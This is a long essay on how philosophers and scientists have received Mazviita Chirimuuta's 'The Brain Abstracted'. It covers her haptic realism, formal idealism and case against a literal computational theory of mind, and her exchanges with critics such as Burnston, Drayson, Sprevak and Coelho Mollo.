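# Reception and Criticism of Mazviita Chirimuuta's "The Brain Abstracted"

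## What the book argues and who has responded

Mazviita Chirimuuta's *The Brain Abstracted* is a study of how neuroscientists simplify the brain, and of what philosophers may conclude from the simplified results. Chirimuuta teaches philosophy at the University of Edinburgh and has a doctorate in vision science from Cambridge. MIT Press published the book in March 2024, and it is free to read online. It has won two prizes, and philosophers and scientists have discussed it in two symposia, one on a blog and one in a journal.

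The book addresses a problem in neurophilosophy, the branch of philosophy that treats the findings of neuroscience as directly relevant to old topics such as perception and agency. Those findings come from simplified models and tightly controlled experiments, which may leave out exactly the features that matter for the mind. In *The Brain Abstracted – Overview and Precis*, Chirimuuta offers what she calls a frivolous comparison to a physics that described only free fall without air resistance, which would be useless to people wondering about the things they see floating and gliding overhead. This is her worst case, and she does not think neuroscience is in quite so bad a state, but she thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to the possibility.

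### The argument

Chirimuuta starts from the brain's complexity. A human brain contains about 85 billion neurons and as many glia, the other main cells of nervous tissue. A grain of salt also has more atoms than anyone could count, but it can still be described because its atoms are alike and regularly arranged, and neurons are neither. The retina alone has an estimated 100 to 150 types of neuron, and a single synapse (the junction across which one neuron signals to another) contains 2,000 to 3,000 kinds of protein. Neurons also change with experience, so the brain is never in exactly the same state twice. Experimenters who repeat a stimulus get a somewhat different response each time, and they normally average the differences away as noise. Each cortical neuron has connections with around 10,000 other cells, and its activity at any moment depends heavily on theirs. The brain also has what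 Chirimuuta calls organizational depth, which means that its parts have intricate parts of their own, unlike the plain metal pieces of a clockwork toy.

No theory could include all of this, so neuroscientists simplify, and Chirimuuta sorts their methods into three strategies. The first is mathematics. A mathematical model leaves details out (abstraction) and usually also represents its target in ways the modeller knows to be false (idealization), as when geneticists assume an infinite breeding population. She argues that even counting simplifies. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Henri Bergson, someone who says that a flock has fifty sheep ignores the differences by which the shepherd recognises each one. In her view, even a very elaborate equation simplifies in this way, because it keeps only quantities. The second strategy is reduction, in which researchers isolate a part of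 the system, or restrict the conditions under which they study it, and assume that the facts they collect will add up to an account of the whole. The third is analogy with something simpler and more familiar, above all the computer.

Hardly anyone disputes that neuroscientists do these things. Chirimuuta's contested claim is that the regularities they find are partly products of the investigation. She calls a regularity an "ideal pattern" if it owes some of its neatness to experimental control and modelling. Her main example is the "simple cell" of the visual cortex, a neuron that researchers modelled as a filter for edges at a particular orientation. Neurons adapt to the statistics of what an experimenter shows them, as the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli argued in 2015, so an animal that sees only simple stimuli may produce simplified responses. Extrapolating from those responses to ordinary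 vision would then be a mistake. Physicists rarely have this problem, because the things they study don't adapt the way a brain does.

From this she draws haptic realism, a position in the philosophy of science named after the word for active touch. Its rival is scientific realism, the view that the best theories of a mature science describe things as they are, independently of us. Every idealized model falls short of that standard. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, Chirimuuta argues that the standard must be at fault, because sciences full of idealized models plainly succeed. Haptic realism holds that scientific knowledge comes from handling and reshaping the thing studied, and that nobody can subtract the investigator's contribution afterwards. It is still a kind of realism because investigators, like a hand exploring an object, make contact with something outside themselves.

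Chirimuuta pairs haptic realism with formal idealism, the view that the success of a mathematical model does not show that the patterns in it exist in nature independently of us. In a conference paper that preceded the book, Chirimuuta (2022) contrasted formal idealism with "formal realism", the idea that scientific representations at their best are a clear window onto nature. She and her realist critics disagree most sharply about whether simplified models might still be true of the brain.

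Chirimuuta's last step is to argue that if the patterns in a model are partly the investigator's work, philosophers cannot read the nature of mind off the model. Philosophers who do so mistake an abstraction for the concrete thing it was abstracted from, an error she calls, reviving an older phrase, the fallacy of misplaced concreteness. Her chief target is the computational theory of mind. On a literal interpretation, a computational model describes computations that the brain really performs. Chirimuuta prefers an analogical interpretation, on which the model is an analogy between the brain and a computer that is useful despite important differences between the two. The literal interpretation often goes together with medium independence, the idea that a computation can be specified and carried out without regard to the particular material that carries it out. Artificial neural networks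 are computer models made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are set by training. They make medium independence tempting because neuroscientists now use them as stand-ins for real brain networks.

Chirimuuta also defends biologism, the claim that only living systems have minds. The kind of impossibility at issue matters, because a thinking machine that is not alive might be logically possible but nomologically impossible, meaning that the laws of nature rule it out.

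### The reflex theory as a test case

The history of reflex theory, which dominated thinking about the brain in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, best illustrates the book's argument. Physiologists had recently explained the knee jerk and other spinal reflexes as arcs, in which a sensory nerve carries a signal in and a motor nerve carries one out to the muscle. Reflex theory extended this explanation to the whole brain, treating all behaviour, however elaborate, as combinations of such arcs. It appealed to many researchers because it resembled the method of classical physics, which had succeeded by breaking things down into elements. Critics at the time objected that it grossly underestimated the brain, and the computational theory replaced it in the middle of the twentieth century.

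In a 2024 article partly based on the book, Chirimuuta asks whether there are significant historical cases of simplification gone wrong, and offers the reflex theory as one. It is a good example because the reflex arc did explain something real in the spinal cord. The mistake was to trust that a part which could be understood in isolation would also explain the whole.

The failure of reflex theory does not show that the computational theory will also fail. Daniel Burnston, a philosopher of neuroscience at Tulane University, points out in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted* (2024) that the idea of the reflex passed from the study of conditioning into modern reinforcement learning, as Chirimuuta acknowledges. Burnston takes such continuity as a sign that scientific frameworks evolve and merge at least as much as they displace one another.

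### Prizes, reviews and symposia

The book won its first prize in 2024, the year it was published. The Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Winner of the 2024 Nayef Al-Rodhan Book Prize Announced* (2024) records the £20,000 award, which is for work that crosses disciplines. Constantine Sandis, who chaired the judges, praised the book for showing that simplification has its place in science but should not lead us to overestimate how well we comprehend the brain. The second prize, the Lakatos Award, is more telling because of its standing among specialists. It goes each year to an outstanding book in the philosophy of science, and an anonymous panel of selectors writes detailed reports on the shortlist. The London School of Economics (LSE) announcement, *Mazviita Chirimuuta wins the 2025 Lakatos Award!* (2025), quotes one selector who called haptic realism a "very attractive general philosophy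 of science". LSE followed the award with an afternoon workshop on neural representation in November 2025. *Lakatos Award Expert Workshop 2025* (2025) lists talks by the philosophers Maria Serban and Nick Shea and the neuroscientist John Krakauer, with five minutes for Chirimuuta to reply to each.

Reviewers also responded warmly. Marais (2024), in *Johanne Marais's Review of Chirimuuta, M., The Brain Abstracted*, reads the book as a call for humility and for neutrality about what the brain ultimately is, and raises no serious objection. Burnston calls it a landmark but criticises it at length. Burnston's main complaint is that Chirimuuta treats each scientific framework as a fixed idea with unchanging parts, which makes her own account of neuroscience a little reductive. For example, she ties mechanism to the picture of a machine with discrete, stable components, while Burnston and other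 current mechanists require only that a system can be decomposed, perhaps by degrees and differently in different contexts.

The first symposium ran on the Brains Blog in May 2024. Chirimuuta contributed five posts, and four philosophers commented. Sprevak discussed her account of computation in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*. Figdor asked her the question in the title of *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, and Coelho Mollo discussed representations in *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*. The fourth commentator was Tina Röck of the University of Dundee. Sprevak, Figdor and Coelho Mollo had belonged to a reading group that worked through the manuscript in Edinburgh in 2021 and 2022, so they already knew the argument well.

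The second symposium, in the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, had a wider group of commentators. The journal's *Call for Abstracts* provided for three commentaries by authors Chirimuuta would invite and up to three from an open competition. The published issue has seven. In *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, guest editor Philipp Haueis (2026) announced the issue in March 2026 and summarised the contributions. Zoe Drayson, and Alexandros Constantinou with colleagues, write on realism. Danielle Williams defends a form of computationalism, and Zed Adams and Jake Browning examine the case for biologism. Nedah Nemati, Ida Momennejad and Nicolás Hinrichs, in the other three commentaries, ask what the book means for scientific practice. Chirimuuta responds in the same issue.

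### Putting the framework to use

Several of these commentators try to build on Chirimuuta's ideas. Nemati asks what separates a productive simplification from an unproductive one if all neuroscience simplifies, a question the reflex theory leaves open. According to Haueis, Nemati expects the answer to vary with the structure of the experiment and with what the project makes psychologically possible for the researchers, and suggests that material properties largely determine whether a simplification is productive. For example, a Skinner box, the chamber in which an animal learns to press a lever for food, is productive because its physical design lets neuroscientists proceed efficiently, as do tools that process data.

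This test of productivity is a natural supplement to haptic realism, which already puts handling at the centre. At least in summary form, though, it is limited because research can be efficient and still be going in the wrong direction. The reflex theory gave its followers plenty to do. To have warned them, a test of productivity would have to consider more than whether experiments ran smoothly.

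Hinrichs applies the framework to hyperscanning, a technique for recording the brain activity of two people at once. In psychotherapy, researchers take synchrony between the therapist's and patient's brains as a sign that the therapy is succeeding. The danger is that they measure synchrony and neglect the harder question of what was happening between the two people when it occurred. As guardrails, Hinrichs proposes that researchers check the neural data against behaviour and reported experience, use methods sensitive to time lags so that they can model influence in both directions, and connect momentary neural events to the course of the whole session. Synchrony could then remain a useful guide to intervention without anyone treating it as the mechanism of empathy.

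This is the most concrete use of the book so far, and a laboratory could adopt its recommendations immediately. However, Hinrichs calls the error that the guardrails should prevent "formal idealism." Chirimuuta calls that error misplaced concreteness, and uses "formal idealism" for the warning against it.

In *Haptic Realism and Indigenous Ways of Knowing*, a contribution to the blog symposium, Röck reads the book as process philosophy, on which the whole world, like the brain, is changing, interconnected and without ready-made objects for us to know. Scientists cope through what Chirimuuta calls domestication, remaking wild things so that people can understand and use them. With very complex systems, domestication may involve a trade-off, because models simple enough to understand lose predictive accuracy, while machine learning predicts well but leaves its users without understanding. Röck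 therefore looks for other ways of knowing and suggests Indigenous or local knowledge, which communities build up through long practical relationships with their surroundings. Such knowledge is embodied and responds to the needs of those who make it, as science does according to haptic realism. Röck wants it to supplement science, which aims at control, and to promote the flourishing of people and other living things.

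Chirimuuta's reply, in the comments below the post, is sympathetic but wary. She recalls that European thinkers of a century ago, including the philosopher Ernst Cassirer, on whom she relies, credited the success of modern science to habits of abstraction that they believed other cultures lacked. Röck's proposal also relies on the idea of an outsider to abstraction, but treats being one as an advantage. Chirimuuta doubts whether someone brought up in one mode of thought can fully adopt another. She still thinks other modes are worth cultivating, and mentions the Stoics, who contemplated the order of the universe to steady themselves rather than to change it. Her doubt seems well placed. Röck is right that the two kinds of knowledge are alike, but a belief can be embodied and useful to a community without being correct, and haptic realism would need a fuller account of error before it could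 justify either kind.

### May philosophers work independently of the science?

In the final chapter, Chirimuuta argues that the clean separation of brain, body and surroundings is itself a simplifying strategy. Scientists may have to adopt it for quantitative modelling, but philosophers who take the separation as fact end up with a modern version of Descartes's dualism, in which the mind is shut inside the head and cut off from the world. Chirimuuta concludes that in such cases philosophers do well to work autonomously from the science. Two readers of the book have objected to the consequences of this advice.

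She illustrates this with a dispute about perception. Disjunctivists hold that seeing a cup and hallucinating one are fundamentally different kinds of mental state, even if the person cannot tell them apart. Tyler Burge rejects this view on the basis of perceptual neuroscience, which explains vision in terms of internal representations and how they are processed. Chirimuuta answers that disjunctivists such as John McDowell aim instead to explain how mind and world relate in a way that defeats scepticism, so they need not accept the framework Burge argues from.

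Burnston finds this "discomfortingly open-ended". If a philosophical aim is enough to justify setting neuroscience aside here, it seems that anyone who finds the evidence inconvenient could use the same justification in ethics or decision theory. Philosophers have learned about agency, rationality and perception by letting their theories interact with the sciences. This interaction sometimes goes wrong, but that is no reason to expect it always will.

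Chirimuuta's advice is narrower than this suggests. It covers only assumptions that scientists make because modelling requires them, not because evidence supports them. Philosophers who ignore such an assumption are not ignoring a finding. But they can identify these assumptions only by studying the science closely, as Chirimuuta does through half the book. So the autonomy she can defend is a freedom to draw different conclusions from neuroscience, and Burnston is right that this does not permit philosophers to stop reading it.

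According to Haueis, Momennejad argues that Chirimuuta underestimates how entangled philosophy and science already are. Neuroscientists study personhood, a standard philosophical topic, and Momennejad's own research deals with memory and the relations between minds. Neuroscientists' notions of control, in turn, go back to philosophers such as Hobbes and Bentham. Momennejad also warns of an "ontological reversal", in which researchers treat optimization models of intelligence as biological fact, when the brain is a dynamic system that works to keep itself in balance.

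That warning is close to Chirimuuta's own, despite the disagreement. Both think that computational models can lead people to mistake a simplification for the brain. But if some of the simplifying ideas came from philosophy, a philosopher who withdraws from neuroscience to escape them may well encounter them in philosophy too.

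## Can simplified models be true of the brain?

In the book, Chirimuuta divides scientific realism into three claims and illustrates them with nuclear physics. A realist believes that protons and neutrons exist regardless of what anyone thinks, that the theory of the nucleus is literally about them, and that the theory is roughly right, since it predicts so well. Realists and their opponents mostly argue about the last claim. Drayson points out in *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories* that most people on both sides agree that theories are true or false, but disagree about how much we know about the unobservable things they describe.

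Formal idealism raises a different doubt, about whether the regularities in a model existed before anyone investigated them. Chirimuuta explains this by contrasting Aristotle with Kant. Aristotle thought that form was in the things themselves, so that a pine tree keeps its form while matter passes through it. Kant attributed form to the knower, whose mind organises what the senses deliver. For example, a book on a table in dappled light sends an ever-changing pattern to the eye, yet we see one stable book. We ordinarily assume that the book was stable all along. Chirimuuta asks her readers not to assume the same of patterns in science, which may be stable because scientific thought had to make them so. She does not think that scientists impose patterns on a formless world. The data suggest many possible patterns, and the goals of the research help determine which ones scientists develop.

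Chirimuuta has three main reasons for this view of neuroscience, and critics have objected to each. The brain is extremely complex, scientists know it by acting on it for practical purposes, and their frameworks describe it in very different ways that do not converge.

### Complexity

Chirimuuta argues that nobody who has looked closely at the brain should share the formal realists' assumption that nature has a simple order for scientists to discover. In her view, neurons and brain states vary so much that the models' neatness is more likely to come from scientists' simplifications than from the brain itself. She compares scientific classification to a low-pass filter, which keeps the broad repetitions in a signal and removes the fine variation.

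Zoe Drayson, a philosopher at the University of California, Davis, replies that realists never needed nature to be simple. According to Haueis's summary of her commentary, *Salvaging scientific realism* (2026), a realist can accept "highly convoluted theories and irregular models", provided that they give us knowledge of a world independent of our minds. Chirimuuta mentions a realist of this kind in a footnote, where she makes an exception for the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who believes in a "dappled" world and thinks our representations of it must be dappled too. If Cartwright's position is coherent, complexity alone refutes only those realists who also expect the truth to be simple.

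Chirimuuta could answer that her question is about the simple theories neuroscientists have, not the convoluted ones Drayson would allow. But a simple model might still be true about the few relations it includes. Figdor gives the example of a free tourist map, which leaves out most of a town but gets the layout of the landmarks right. Chirimuuta replies that the comparison fails for artificial neural networks because they omit things known to matter for cognition, such as the anatomy of neurons and neurotransmitters. This is a good reply about those networks, but it relies on checking them against what we know of the brain, and another model might pass that check. It gives no general reason to think that a simplified model must be wrong about the relations it keeps.

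### The ten-dimensions argument

Figdor also questions Chirimuuta's claim that the brain's complexity is "an insurmountable obstacle" to a unified theory of how the brain produces cognition. Figdor asks why such a theory should be impossible rather than just hard to find. Chirimuuta replies in the comments with an argument from her chapter on the motor cortex, the part of the brain that helps control movement.

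Suppose researchers record from 100 neurons in the motor cortex while a monkey reaches for something. At each moment they have 100 firing rates, which they can treat as one point in a space with 100 axes. Because nobody can picture such a space, researchers use dimensionality reduction, a family of statistical methods that replace the original axes with a few new ones while keeping as much of the important variation as possible. They can then plot the activity as a path and compare it with the movement of the arm.

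Chirimuuta's argument has three premises. An explanatory theory must be understandable to the best-qualified specialists. People cannot make sense of relationships that need more than about ten dimensions to depict, which she takes to be a fixed limit of human cognition. The brain activity relevant to a task probably has more dimensions than that, especially outside the laboratory. She concludes that neuroscientists can have partial, low-dimensional explanations, but no single theory that captures all the relevant relationships.

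Figdor was not persuaded that explanation requires understanding. One could argue for such a requirement, Figdor wrote, but it seems to go beyond what neuroscientific explanation needs. In her last reply, which ended the exchange on this point, Chirimuuta cited recent work on scientific understanding by the philosophers Angela Potochnik, Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt. She holds that what counts as explanatory depends partly on the goals and mental limits of the scientists who want the explanation, but she does not want to replace explanation with a subjective feeling of insight.

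Her first premise is respectable, but it fits awkwardly with a later part of the book. According to Burnston, when Chirimuuta discusses artificial networks whose workings nobody can follow, she suggests revising the notion of understanding so that predictive knowledge of observable patterns is enough. If so, a theory with hundreds of dimensions could also give us understanding, despite the limit of ten dimensions.

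The second premise is also doubtful, because people often understand a system through its rules without picturing its states. It takes 54 numbers to give the positions and velocities of the sun and eight planets, but astronomers understand the solar system because one law of gravitation covers every pair of bodies. Chirimuuta could reply that neurons are too unlike one another to obey any such law. That may well be true, but then the obstacle is the variety of neurons, and the number ten adds little to the argument.

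Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that there is a limit to what people can understand. A realist can accept that no one will ever have a complete theory of the brain and still believe that partial theories are true of the parts they describe. To support formal idealism, Chirimuuta needs a reason to think that these partial theories reflect the investigator as well as the brain.

### Knowledge through handling

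Haptic realism is meant to supply that reason. Someone who taps and turns a melon learns how hard it is and where to cut it, and could not learn this without touching it. Chirimuuta thinks research is similar, and that its purposes affect its results. Neurobiologists who hope to treat memory loss will describe the hippocampus, a region important for memory, differently from machine-learning researchers who want to build artificial agents. In her closing post on the Brains Blog, Chirimuuta adds that scientists shape what they study physically as well as conceptually. They breed laboratory animals in which certain causal relationships are easier to see than in the wild type, so the animals are partly artefacts.

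Drayson's answer, again in Haueis's summary, uses an old distinction between how scientists arrive at a claim (the context of discovery) and what entitles them to believe it (the context of justification). The hope of treating memory loss may explain why a laboratory studied the hippocampus and which questions it asked, but other scientists can examine the evidence without sharing that hope.

Drayson seems to be right about purposes. An electrician's plan and a plumber's plan of the same house look different, and both can be accurate. The physical side of the interaction is harder to set aside because it affects the evidence. According to Burnston, critics of the work on simple cells complained that experimenters had found them mainly in anaesthetised or non-behaving animals. The claim that simple cells exist rests on recordings from those animals. If the anaesthetic changed the responses,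 it changed the justification for the claim, regardless of how the researchers first got the idea.

A realist can still fall back on the more modest claim that cells in this condition, shown these stimuli, respond like filters for edges. That claim would be true regardless of what anyone thought about it. Whether the cells respond the same way in an awake animal that is looking around would remain open, but researchers can investigate this by recording from one. Drayson's distinction therefore needs to be supplemented with ordinary experimental caution, which realists have always been able to recommend.

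Chirimuuta has replied to Drayson and the other commentators in *Responses to commentaries* (2026). The abstract on PhilPeople lists the epistemology of science and metaphysical concerns as two of its three themes. In the book she already argues that research goes in cycles, and that each round of handling prepares the object for the next, so no one can separate the knower's contribution from the result. This is a stronger claim than that experiments alter what they study, and the simple cell is a good case for testing it.

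### How frameworks change

Chirimuuta also believes that different frameworks give "unrecognizably different descriptions" of the brain. Researchers use them for different tasks without combining them, and new frameworks tend to replace old ones. Burnston treats this as a consequence of her other views, but it can also serve as evidence for them. If researchers were all uncovering the same independent structure, we would expect their descriptions to converge over time.

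Researchers once thought that individual cells in the motor cortex coded for basic movements, which combined to form an action. Critics then argued that the basic unit was the activity of the whole population of cells. Chirimuuta sees such episodes as cases of scientists adopting one set of simplifying assumptions, discovering its limits and replacing it with another.

Burnston thinks this is incomplete, as the survival of reflex ideas in reinforcement learning suggests. An idea from the work on simple cells has also survived. That work assumed that visual signals pass forward in stages, from cells that detect simple features to cells that detect complicated ones, and the deep convolutional networks that scientists now use to model vision share this idea. Chirimuuta also acknowledges this continuity. Burnston complains that she doesn't explain when such changes are justified, either by data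 or by contact with other ideas. As an alternative, Burnston mentions integrative pluralism, on which scientists should make distinct frameworks work together wherever they can, and historical studies of how concepts such as the gene have changed.

The examples favour Burnston, but they do not establish realism, and Burnston does not claim that they do. An idea can survive because it is useful or easy to build into a machine, and a mistake can pass from one framework to the next. Burnston welcomes the book as a corrective to a philosophy of neuroscience that has been too realist, and agrees that most psychological concepts do not correspond neatly to separate mechanisms in the brain. The history of neuroscience therefore gives formal idealism less support than Chirimuuta supposes, but it does not give her opponents much support either.

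### Representations and cautious realism

Chirimuuta concludes that philosophers should stay neutral on whether the things neuroscientists describe are real. Her critics have tested this neutrality most carefully on representations, the brain states that supposedly stand for things in the world. On her account, neuroscientists liken these states to public representations such as words and pictures, which can be about things they have no physical contact with. The analogy lets researchers relate a neuron's firing to an object across the room and ignore the many causal steps between them.

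Coelho Mollo accepts the analogy but rejects the neutrality. Chirimuuta grants that representations are extremely fruitful, appear in many successful explanations, and may even be fundamental to explanation in cognitive science. Coelho Mollo takes this as a strong reason for cautious realism, the view that representations exist and that our idealised descriptions capture their central features to a good approximation.

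Coelho Mollo also doubts that simplification is the main purpose of talking about representations, and considers it at best a fortunate side-effect. Cognitive scientists want to know how an animal manages to suit its behavior to its surroundings, which is a question about the relation between the animal and distant things. A scientist who listed every causal step between them would be explaining something else.

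Realists have long argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. Chirimuuta answers that scientists aim at knowledge they can use, and complexity usually makes knowledge harder to use. A model can therefore succeed because it departs from the truth. This is convincing when success means prediction or control, but less so for representations if Coelho Mollo is right about what cognitive scientists are trying to explain. In that case, a representation's relation to distant things is part of the phenomenon, not just a convenient way to model it.

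In her reply Chirimuuta largely agrees that researchers leave out the intermediate steps to bring this relation into view. She explains that she stays neutral because she thinks the mind sciences have suffered from imitating physics, and she sees the same imperialism in the project of naturalizing representation, which tries to account for it in the terms of other sciences. On informational teleosemantics, the version Coelho Mollo favours, what a brain state represents depends on its causal relations and its biological function. Chirimuuta believes that committing to the existence of representations means, in practice, joining the naturalizing project. She would rather let scientists use the term autonomously, for their own explanatory purposes. She could also accept representations as basic or emergent, so long as nobody tried to derive them from anything else. She writes that the world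 is too complex for a clean unification of the sciences to succeed without gross distortion, and she ends by saying that she is a realist at heart.

Coelho Mollo answered that naturalizing representation need no longer mean reducing it. Teleosemantics now draws on cognitive science and on the biology of learning and development. Scientists may use the notion of representation without waiting for philosophers to naturalize it, but that does not mean philosophers cannot naturalize it. Coelho Mollo thinks that successful science requires gross distortion, and suspects that the disagreement with Chirimuuta is more about perspective than substance.

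After this exchange, Chirimuuta's neutrality looks more like a policy than a conclusion. She has explained why she does not want to commit to representations, but this does not show that the evidence for them is weak, and the basic representations she would accept are as real as any that Coelho Mollo wants. The evidence may still be weaker than Coelho Mollo thinks. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, disputes arguments for representations that appeal to observation and manipulation, and holds that our commitment to representations should depend on how well the theories that posit them are supported. That test is more demanding than fruitfulness, and a realist can apply it one theory at a time.

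Chirimuuta returned to autonomy in a comment on Frances Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation*. Egan treats talk of representation in computational theories as a gloss on causal explanations. In *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Chirimuuta objects to concluding from this that our ordinary notion of representation is suspect. She argues that scientific explanation is confined to causes from the start, so it is not a discovery that nothing else appears in it. Egan replies, in *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, that nobody has to choose between causal explanation and the ordinary notion, and that the two are not always separable. When we explain what people do by their beliefs, we give causes and judge their rationality at once. This is a difficulty for autonomy as a general policy, because autonomy requires a boundary that everyday explanation regularly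 crosses.

### The neuron and the simple cell

Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the neutrality. As Haueis reports their commentary, haptic realism relies on causal notions such as interaction with the brain, and these need a metaphysical interpretation because the interaction either is or is not independent of our minds.

Both answers are awkward for Chirimuuta. Suppose a researcher lowers an electrode into an animal's visual cortex, shows the animal a bar of light and records a burst of activity. If the electrode, the cell and the causal connection between them exist independently of us, then the researcher knows some facts of the kind realists believe in, and Chirimuuta must explain why such knowledge stops where it does. If the interaction is instead another pattern that gets its form from the investigator, it cannot show that investigators are in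 touch with something outside themselves, which is what made haptic realism a kind of realism. Kant faced a similar difficulty. His contemporary Friedrich Jacobi complained that Kant needed things in themselves to act on our senses, but also held that we can apply the concept of cause only to things as they appear to us.

The objection is more specific in the case of neurons, where Constantinou and colleagues find a tension between saying that brains literally have them and saying that they are ideal patterns. Chirimuuta has reasons for saying both. Her case for the brain's complexity begins with a count of its neurons, and it would lose its force if neurons were only a useful way of speaking. But neurons also resemble ideal patterns, because the categories anatomists sort them into ignore differences between individual cells that may affect how they work.

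Chirimuuta says in a footnote that the changeability of living things is plain from looking at them and does not depend on sophisticated theory. This protects part of her argument, but it does not cover facts such as the number of proteins in a synapse, which can't be learned just by looking. At least some of the evidence that the brain is too complex for literal description is itself a literal description from neuroscience.

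The tension eases if ideal patterns come in degrees. The definition allows this, since more or less of a pattern's neatness may come from the experimenter. A neuron has a membrane and branches whether or not anyone is recording from it, and microscopes and electrodes give independent evidence that it exists. The category "Purkinje cell", a type of neuron in the cerebellum, leaves out differences among real cells, but the cells it groups together do resemble one another. The category "simple cell" depends much more on the experiment, because the response that defines it may change when the animal wakes up or sees a richer scene.

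Chirimuuta could accept this ranking and keep her warning about the simple cell, but she would have to give up the stronger claim that the investigator's contribution cannot be separated out at all. We can say that a simple cell depends more on the experiment than a neuron does only if we can estimate what the experiment contributed. Researchers can make at least a rough estimate by changing the stimulus or the state of the animal and seeing which parts of the response remain.

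## Does the brain literally compute?

Most neuroscientists who say that neurons compute mean it literally. David Marr, who helped to found the computational study of vision, gave a well-known example in the early 1980s. Certain cells on the route from the eye to the visual cortex respond to edges, the places in an image where light gives way to dark. Marr modelled these cells with a function called the Laplacian of Gaussian, which blurs the image and then measures how fast the slope of its brightness changes at each point. The output changes sign at an edge, so a device that computes the function can find edges, and Marr proposed that the cells compute it. Chirimuuta explains in *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models* that supporters of this literal interpretation appeal to how well mature models predict the data.

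In the book, Chirimuuta compares Marr's model with the recordings he relied on. The model responds equally to light and dark edges, whereas the cells responded more to the light ones. Marr left this difference out as noise, but she thinks another scientist would have been equally justified in building it into the model. The similarity between the cells and the model therefore depends partly on Marr's choices. On her analogical interpretation, we should say only that the cells behave like something that computes the function.

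### From simplification to analogy

Her argument for this interpretation starts from the fact that computational models simplify the brain both through mathematics and through analogy with a machine. The analogy lets researchers ignore whatever the brain does not share with the machine. In the 1930s, Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist who turned to biology, tried to use mathematics without the analogy, writing equations directly for processes such as the nerve impulse. Colleagues complained that his models were too unrealistic to be useful. Modeling by analogy overtook his approach after 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that small networks of highly simplified neurons could act as logic gates, the building blocks of a digital computer.

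Scientists in other fields use analogies without taking them literally. Physicists have usefully modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid without concluding that it is one. Chirimuuta asks for the same restraint in neuroscience. If computational models succeed because they simplify, their success shows only that it is useful to treat the brain as if it computed.

In *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, a post on an earlier version of this argument, Chirimuuta presents analogy as a third option for people who think "the brain is a computer" must be either literally true or a mere metaphor. Analogy also lets her avoid a hard problem about implementation, the relation between a computation and the physical thing that carries it out. Being able to match the thing's states to the steps of the computation can't be enough, because with sufficient ingenuity we could match the jostling molecules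 of a brick wall to the steps of a word processor. Philosophers disagree about what more to require, but someone who says only that the brain is like a computer doesn't have to settle the question.

### The calculator and the compiler

Sprevak agrees that computational models simplify the brain but denies that this makes them mere analogies. If it did, our simplified descriptions of devices that everyone agrees are computers would be mere analogies too.

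An eight-digit pocket calculator cannot display the sum of 60,000,000 and 50,000,000, because the answer, 110,000,000, has nine digits. The addition function has a value for every pair of numbers, so strictly speaking the calculator does not compute it. The calculator might also fail in a vat of sea water or inside an active MRI scanner. We still say that it adds, and we mean this literally. A computational description can therefore be literal even if it holds only in favourable circumstances, as Chirimuuta thinks computational descriptions of the simple cell do.

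Sprevak's other example is the optimizing compiler, a program that translates what a programmer writes into instructions for a particular machine. To save time or energy, it may reorder the steps, replace a calculation with a look-up table or add operations that might be useful later. A programmer who writes a loop to add the numbers from 1 to 100 may end up with machine code that contains no loop, only the answer, 5,050. Engineers still describe the machine in terms of the program the programmer wrote, and Sprevak thinks this description is literal, at a suitable level of abstraction.

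The calculator example is enough to refute the inference. The compiler example is less convincing, because a compiler may change the steps as long as the results stay the same. If it removes the loop, it is still literally true that the machine gives the right total, but not that it adds the numbers one at a time. This matters in neuroscience, where a model often specifies how the brain gets a result as well as what the result is. Such a model could be literally true about the result but only an analogy for the steps.

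### A computer without an engineer

In the comments below Sprevak's post, Chirimuuta concedes that idealization alone does not show that a system isn't computing. Her case rests instead on a difference between calculators and brains. We know that a calculator computes because people designed its causal structure to fit the formalism closely enough. Nobody designed the brain, and she asks why we should think that evolution "has operated like a computer engineer". Neuroscientists idealize the computation, as everyone does with calculators, but they also treat a living organ as a manufactured device to filter out the biology. In her view, this additional step favours the analogical interpretation.

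Sprevak answers that evolution could take the engineer's place. Animals have to survive, keep their bodies intact and reproduce, and these needs give rise to fairly well-defined computational problems. Natural selection would tune the brain's messy hardware to solve them, and a brain tuned in this way would literally compute. This is plausible for some tasks. A desert ant that wanders in search of food and then heads straight home must somehow combine the distances and directions of its outward path. But natural selection can favour solutions that involve no computation, as when thick fur solves the problem of keeping warm. Sprevak still needs a reason to think that the brain solves its problems by computing, beyond the fact that we can state them mathematically.

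In the discussion below Sprevak's post, the philosopher Mohan Matthen says he thinks that brains compute various functions, including addition, under suitable interpretations. An interpretation, in Matthen's sense, is a function that assigns a numerical expression to each physical state of a calculator. After someone presses 2, + and 3, the calculator is in a state that stands for "2 + 3", and it then moves to a state that stands for "5". The calculator's designer intended a particular interpretation. Matthen thinks the brain can have interpretations without a designer, and would use biological function as a guide to decoding what it does. Matthen agrees with Chirimuuta that evolution did not work like an engineer, but is inclined to think that it produced a computer anyway.

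Matthen also denies that the calculator is a case of idealization, arguing that a good one gives the correct sum for any numbers it receives. The example of 60,000,000 + 50,000,000 shows otherwise, but this matters little because Matthen and Sprevak agree that calculators literally add. Even a brick wall can be interpreted as computing, so the case for saying that cells literally compute has to rest mainly on their biological function. If a group of cells evolved because its activity tracked the sum of two quantities, we would have a good reason to say that it adds. How many cells are like this is an empirical question, and we can't settle it by pointing out that the brain has no designer or that its activity can be interpreted as computation.

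### The protein and the weather

Chirimuuta ended the exchange with a comment limiting her claim to digital computers, which are the computers most people know and the ones neuroscientists run their models on. She notes in *The Details Might Just Matter* that engineers design these machines so that software is independent of hardware, but that neuroscientists get only a partial and highly simplified picture when they transfer this division to the brain. In living things, she argues, structure and function depend on each other.

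In her exchange with Figdor, Chirimuuta compares the brain to a folded protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape determines what it can do. An enzyme, for instance, has a pocket that fits the molecule it acts on. If heat unfolds the chain, the amino acids are all still there but the enzyme stops working. She thinks brains are similar, so nobody could replicate their functions, except very roughly, without replicating some of the tissue's structure.

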